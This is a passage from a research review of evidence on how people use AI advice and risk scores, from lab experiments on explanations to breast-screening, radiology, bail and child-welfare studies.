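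Their figures are good evidence against a large benefit everywhere, but weaker evidence that displays make no difference, because an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose explanations make people accept all advice 10 percentage points more often. Where the AI is 20 points more accurate than people, accuracy rises by 2 points, and where it is 20 points less accurate, accuracy falls by 2. An equal mix of such experiments would show an average effect of zero, even though explanations changed accuracy in every one. The actual experiments do differ this much, with more than 90% of the variation in their results reflecting real differences between them rather than chance.

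The analysis also compares different experiments, and those that displayed confidence may have differed from the rest in their tasks, users and AI systems. It records only whether a score was shown, so it treats calibrated and meaningless scores alike. It also makes no distinction between explanations that highlight a word and those that give a careful argument.

The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since automated this work in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. In these newer experiments, however, explanations were linked to larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call the finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. Persuasive explanations from a stronger AI would also produce gains over people alone. The paper reports no such link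 between explanations and doing better than both people alone and AI alone, which would be harder to achieve by persuasion.

### Explanations that expose mistakes

Most of this evidence suggests that an explanation helps when it lets the user tell right advice from wrong, and that otherwise it tends to make all advice more persuasive or to change nothing. The experiments in which explanations clearly helped are the best test of this.

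The largest effect comes from the third experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, in which 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from a version of ChatGPT that was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
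| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| A person's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which persuasion alone cannot do. They also raised people's accuracy above the AI's 60%. This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations on the same kind of question. The new experiment even used human explanations from theirs.

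Those human explanations may be the reason for the difference. A researcher had written a short argument for every wrong option, in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones, which removed the signs a reader might use to spot a mistake. When a language model answers wrongly, its reasoning probably contains an error, and a reader with the question on the same screen can find it. Readers couldn't do this with the visual puzzles, because they had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes before checking it.

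The probabilities were also less useful than in the earlier experiment because the model often assigned very high ones to wrong answers, so the explanation had more to add. But each group had only 20 students, the correction rate is based on four questions, and even the best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Larger experiments had similar results, with smaller gains. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a type of AI that first detects easily understood features and then bases its answer only on those. One task used suspicious emails, with features such as time pressure and a request to reply. The other used pictures of two sparrow species, with features such as a striped chest and a white throat. The AI was right on eight of every ten items, and 705 people took part across the two tasks.

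People who saw only the AI's label were right on 55% of the emails the AI got wrong, while people who also saw the list of features were right on 68%. Because the AI was wrong on just a fifth of the emails, overall accuracy rose only from 81% to 83%, a difference that could be chance. A similar display in a complaints office might read "mentions a refund: yes; mentions damage: no". A clerk who had read about a broken lamp in the letter would see that the sorter had missed the damage.

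Another group could correct the features and see the AI's answer change. They corrected wrongly detected features much more often than right ones (33% against 5% for the sparrows), so they understood the features. On the sparrows, those who used this option were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the label. But about a third of the group never used it, and leaving them out may select for more diligent participants. With them included, the group's accuracy was 83%, not significantly better than with the label alone.

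People who corrected features had seen the AI's mistakes, and they also rated it lower on one question about trust, whether it could do better than a novice. An explanation that works by exposing errors will probably reduce trust somewhat, but a company that judged its display by clerks' trust would count that loss as a failure.

A small study of professionals fits the mechanism less clearly. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings. When they used the AI to check work they had already done, their median performance was about 30% better with a version that included explanations than with one that didn't. The explanations showed which signals had influenced the AI, a type of information that had helped little in the beer-review study. But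 this version also displayed the AI's confidence and decision threshold, so the gain may have come from those. It may also have helped that the specialists could judge whether a highlighted signal made sense and had formed their own opinions first.

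## Evidence from hospitals, courts and child welfare

Most people in the experiments so far were new to the task and had only a few cents at stake. Radiologists, judges and child-welfare workers have years of practice and may have to answer for their mistakes. They also often have information about a case that the system lacks. The systems in this section produce risk scores rather than confidence scores. A risk score estimates the probability of an event such as cancer or a missed court date. As with confidence scores, professionals have to decide when to follow the score, and their employers have to decide what it should trigger.

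### Breast screening: a score that sets the number of readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely reduce this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

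In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images.

The AI therefore never cleared a woman by itself. It only determined which examinations received a second reading. Examinations rated low or intermediate risk had the same number of readers, so routing depended on a single threshold.

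According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. If every examination would otherwise have had two readings, and each one in the AI group had either one or two, the average fell to about 1.12. About 12% of examinations, or roughly one in nine, therefore went to a second radiologist.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reporting how many cancers each method had missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The detection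 rates in the first row come from the review.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

False alarms did not increase noticeably. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group for further tests, and that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

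The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than with double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI system therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the interval cancer rate had not changed, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from cancers that would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more favourable view, because most of the additional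 cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It also cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%.

#### Why one reader was usually enough

The routing rule works only if the score separates likely cancers from unlikely ones. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tests an AI score from 1 to 10 on 13,896 past examinations, a sample with an unusually large number of cancers. The score was 10 for 880 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and for 122 of the 305 interval cancers, which they had not found.

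If a programme used a second reader only for examinations with a score of 10, the other 69 screen-detected cancers would depend on one radiologist. In 21 of these cases, only one of the two original readers had marked the image as suspicious. A single reader would miss about half of those, or roughly 10 of the 949 cancers. However, the score would also draw attention to 122 cancers that two radiologists had missed, although some may not have been visible even on a second look. This calculation makes it plausible that MASAI could reduce readings without detecting fewer cancers, but the Norwegian sample came from a different programme and nobody acted on its scores.

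#### What the trial can attribute to the score

MASAI compared two whole systems, so random assignment shows that the AI system worked as a whole but cannot separate the possible causes. The AI group may have done better because second readings went to the examinations most likely to show cancer, because the software helped radiologists find cancers, or because radiologists looked harder at examinations they knew to be high-risk.

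Two other studies in the review come closer to testing the parts. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any examination above a set score went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). In the Korean study AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each examination, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls.

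So a score seems to help both when it only routes cases and when it only assists the reader. But the studies differ too much to show how much routing and assistance each contributed in Sweden, and the review advises against using their combined average. MASAI also didn't compare ways of showing the score, so its success is not evidence that bands work better than exact numbers.

### Radiologists who see a probability

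When radiologists see an AI's probability but make every decision themselves, the benefit can disappear. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Agarwal and Moehring also ran the fact-checking experiment described earlier.

The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of real past patients. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories. To judge the answers, the study counted an abnormality as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%.

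The AI matched this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Showing radiologists the AI's probabilities shrank the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make them more accurate on average. They also took 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, moved their probabilities about 4% closer to the specialists' standard.

The average hides two opposite effects:

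| AI's probability of an abnormality | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Radiologists became more accurate |
| 20% to 60% | Radiologists became less accurate |

The AI helped when the radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were already confident that nothing was wrong.

#### Too little weight, and some evidence counted twice

To explain the harm, Agarwal and colleagues used the same kind of model as for the fact-checkers to estimate how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own reading. They estimated that radiologists raised the odds from the AI's evidence to the power of 0.26 and the odds from their own reading to the power of 0.88, compared with 0.8 and 1.6 for the fact-checkers.

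Suppose an abnormality occurs in 20% of patients, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a patient a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so its evidence multiplies the usual odds by four. The radiologist's own reading suggests 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. With the estimated powers, the radiologist's final probability is about 17%. If the two sources were independent, the correct probability would be 31%.

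Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why accuracy fell, because someone who moves only part of the way in the right direction still improves, though by less. The radiologists must sometimes have moved in the wrong direction.

They did so because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so their estimates are not independent. If the AI's 50% comes from a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed, it adds no evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 10%. A radiologist who treats it as a second opinion counts the shadow twice. Consistent with this, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, whereas the best combination of the two sources would have lowered them.

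This suggests that displaying uncertain scores is risky because a probability of 40% looks like a warning when the disease is rare, even if it should reassure someone who has already found nothing. A label such as "uncertain" might prompt a weaker reaction, but the experiment didn't test one.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. The fact-checking experiment also supported automating the cases where the AI was confident. Showing probabilities for the remaining cases made almost no difference in that experiment, whereas showing them to radiologists could do harm.

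The result may not apply to every hospital. The specialists' average opinion is not proof of disease, although the main findings held under several other standards. The AI is an academic model from 2019. The radiologists knew that their answers would not affect a patient, but they probably took the task seriously, since they were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays. The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, and 48% did better with it. Experience did not predict who would benefit, but a 2026 study by Martin, cited in the paper, found that people who knew their own accuracy better were more likely to benefit. This agrees with the experiment on judging people's ages.

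### Bail decisions: three labels and a recommendation

Courts provide evidence about the labels themselves. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 such decisions in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces a checklist of 12 questions that court staff used to calculate a score. A pending case added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. A court officer then described the case to the judge by telephone. The judge could hear the risk label but not the score, and decided within a few minutes.

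In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release defendants labelled low-risk or moderate-risk without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the label, which had previously been optional. A judge only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk", to override the recommendation.

#### Thirteen points against fourteen

Defendants with higher scores differ from those with lower ones in many ways, so simply comparing the three groups would reveal little about the effect of the labels. Defendants just above and just below a threshold are much more alike. For example, someone with a pending case, a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse has 13 points and is labelled "moderate". A similar defendant who also has a prior felony conviction has 14 points and is labelled "high". If judges treat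 these two defendants very differently, the label or the recommendation is the likely reason.

The felony conviction itself could also matter, and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have one (about 60% compared with 40%). This difference also existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap at the threshold before and after June 2011 and subtracted one from the other. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges released the lower-scoring defendants without requiring money.

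| Threshold | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (13 points) against high (14) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low (5 points) against moderate (6) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 (could be chance) |

The second row isolates the effect of a label. After the law, defendants with five and six points received the same recommendation, but being labeled "low" instead of "moderate" still raised their chance of release without payment by about 10 percentage points.

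The first row also includes the effect of the recommendation. Some of the change of 6.2 percentage points could have come from judges who had ignored the labels and now had to consider them. Albright estimated from the gaps at the lower threshold that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the rest, the recommendation itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants who scored 14 points, judges released only 16% without requiring money, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

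The moderate band also obscured differences in risk. Judges released defendants at similar rates from 6 points to 13, although a higher score meant a higher predicted risk.

#### A recommendation as protection from blame

The recommendation changed decisions even when it gave the judge no new information. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no points, so any judge could see that they were low-risk. Before the law, judges released 66% of these defendants without requiring money. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points.

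Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. When the legislature recommends release, it shares responsibility if the person released commits a crime. The results support this explanation, but the court records don't directly measure judges' fear of blame.

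The paper also cites a 2024 study by Hausman on American immigration detention. Releases fell by half after the authorities removed the release recommendation from their system. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so this study, unlike the Kentucky one, can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The law had less effect on the number of people in jail. An issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The increase may have been small partly because many defendants could already pay for their release, so dropping the payment did not always change who was released.

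#### Different responses for Black and white defendants

Defendants with the same risk label did not benefit equally. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that the law raised the rate of release without payment by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants with low or moderate risk, but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The two groups had received similar treatment before the law, but afterwards white defendants were about 10 points more likely to be released without payment.

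Black defendants had higher scores on average, so there would have been a gap of 3.3 points across all risk levels even if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points, which means judges' overrides accounted for most of it.

Most of the racial difference in how often judges followed the recommendation came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants followed it less often for everyone. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining quarter could be chance, or some judges may have treated their own Black and white defendants differently. In either case, judges as a group followed the recommendation less often for Black defendants, and a check of the risk scores alone would not have revealed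 this.

In felony sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which judges more often rejected a recommendation of probation when the low-risk offender was Black. Black offenders' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar offenders.

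A more recent field study, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025), had more encouraging results. It compared defendants who entered jail just before and just after a risk score came into use. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money and detained fewer, mainly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly.

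### Child welfare: a fault that displayed the wrong scores

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study what professionals do when a score is wrong, which none of the court studies shows. Since August 2016, the county has used a risk model to help the staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect. They decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending a social worker to investigate.

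The model gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had calculated some scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and checked whether workers' decisions followed those or the displayed ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

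The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more calls with high scores and fewer with low ones. Among calls that warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong:

| Displayed score | Was it correct? | Share of calls investigated |
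|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory label | All calls with the label | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Label displayed in error | 57% |

The results of investigations supported workers' decisions on calls whose displayed scores were too low. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were about equally likely to investigate a call that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score they saw.

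They were less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of the overestimated calls only in the highest range, and even there they investigated 57% of those with a mistaken mandatory label.

#### Did the workers notice the mistakes?

These figures do not prove that any worker recognised a wrong score. Workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. A worker might decide to send someone after reading that a family had been investigated several times, and those investigations would also have made the correct score high. The decision would then agree with the correct score even if the worker never compared the displayed score with the facts.

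Which explanation is right makes little difference to the children, but it matters for the design of a display, because the protection came from the workers' access to other information. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point, and add that these workers had learned to judge calls before the tool existed and that new staff might depend on it more. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

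The fault affected some kinds of families more than others, so it was not a randomised experiment. The recalculated score is what the model should have displayed, and it could still be a poor estimate of the risk to a child. But researchers could not ethically show false risk scores to staff handling real reports of abuse, so an accident like this is probably the best evidence available.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that the tool had widened racial gaps in which calls the workers investigated. Later research on a child-neglect screening algorithm in Pennsylvania, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that staff reduced a racial disparity in the algorithm's recommendations. Human discretion narrowed a gap there but widened one in Kentucky, so an organisation cannot assume that its staff will be fairer than the system, or the reverse.

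### Which way professionals err

The laboratory experiments with misleading confidence mostly found over-reliance, with people accepting more wrong answers when the display showed "high" or an inflated percentage. The professionals in this section more often gave the system too little weight. Radiologists shifted their judgments only slightly toward those of an AI that performed better than most of them, and judges rejected many recommendations to release. Call workers declined to investigate a third of the calls with a mandatory label, though this was often reasonable.

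The difference between laboratories and workplaces doesn't fully explain the contrast, because the loan specialists and fact-checkers took part in online experiments and also followed the AI too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters. Studies that find over-reliance mostly concern diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where someone could in principle establish the truth. Under-reliance appears mostly in studies of predictions about people, which nobody can make with certainty. The judges fit this pattern, but the radiologists don't, since they were making diagnoses and still gave the AI too little weight.

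In courts and child welfare, people seem to err in the direction that is less dangerous for them. Judges resisted advice to be lenient, and call workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. Both groups leaned toward the cautious action, whether that meant following the system or overriding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a contrary study of sentencing in Maryland, where judges were more likely to accept recommendations that clerical errors had made too lenient than ones they had made too harsh.

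The radiologists, by contrast, lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. This is evidence against an explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of liability made the radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. However, the radiologists were reading past cases, so no patient could sue them.

Most laboratory tasks avoid this complication by attaching similar penalties to both kinds of mistake. They also have known correct answers, which workplaces often lack. In Kentucky, it isn't clear that an override was an error. The legislature chose to recommend release for everyone below 14 points. Albright calculates that a threshold of 4 would have matched how often judges were already releasing people without payment. A judge who overrode the recommendation may have agreed with the predicted risk but disagreed about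 how much risk to accept. Similarly, clerks may keep checking complaints marked "high" because they distrust the score or because they think a misrouted complaint does more harm than the company assumed. The company should ask them which it is, since better calibration would help only if they distrust the score.
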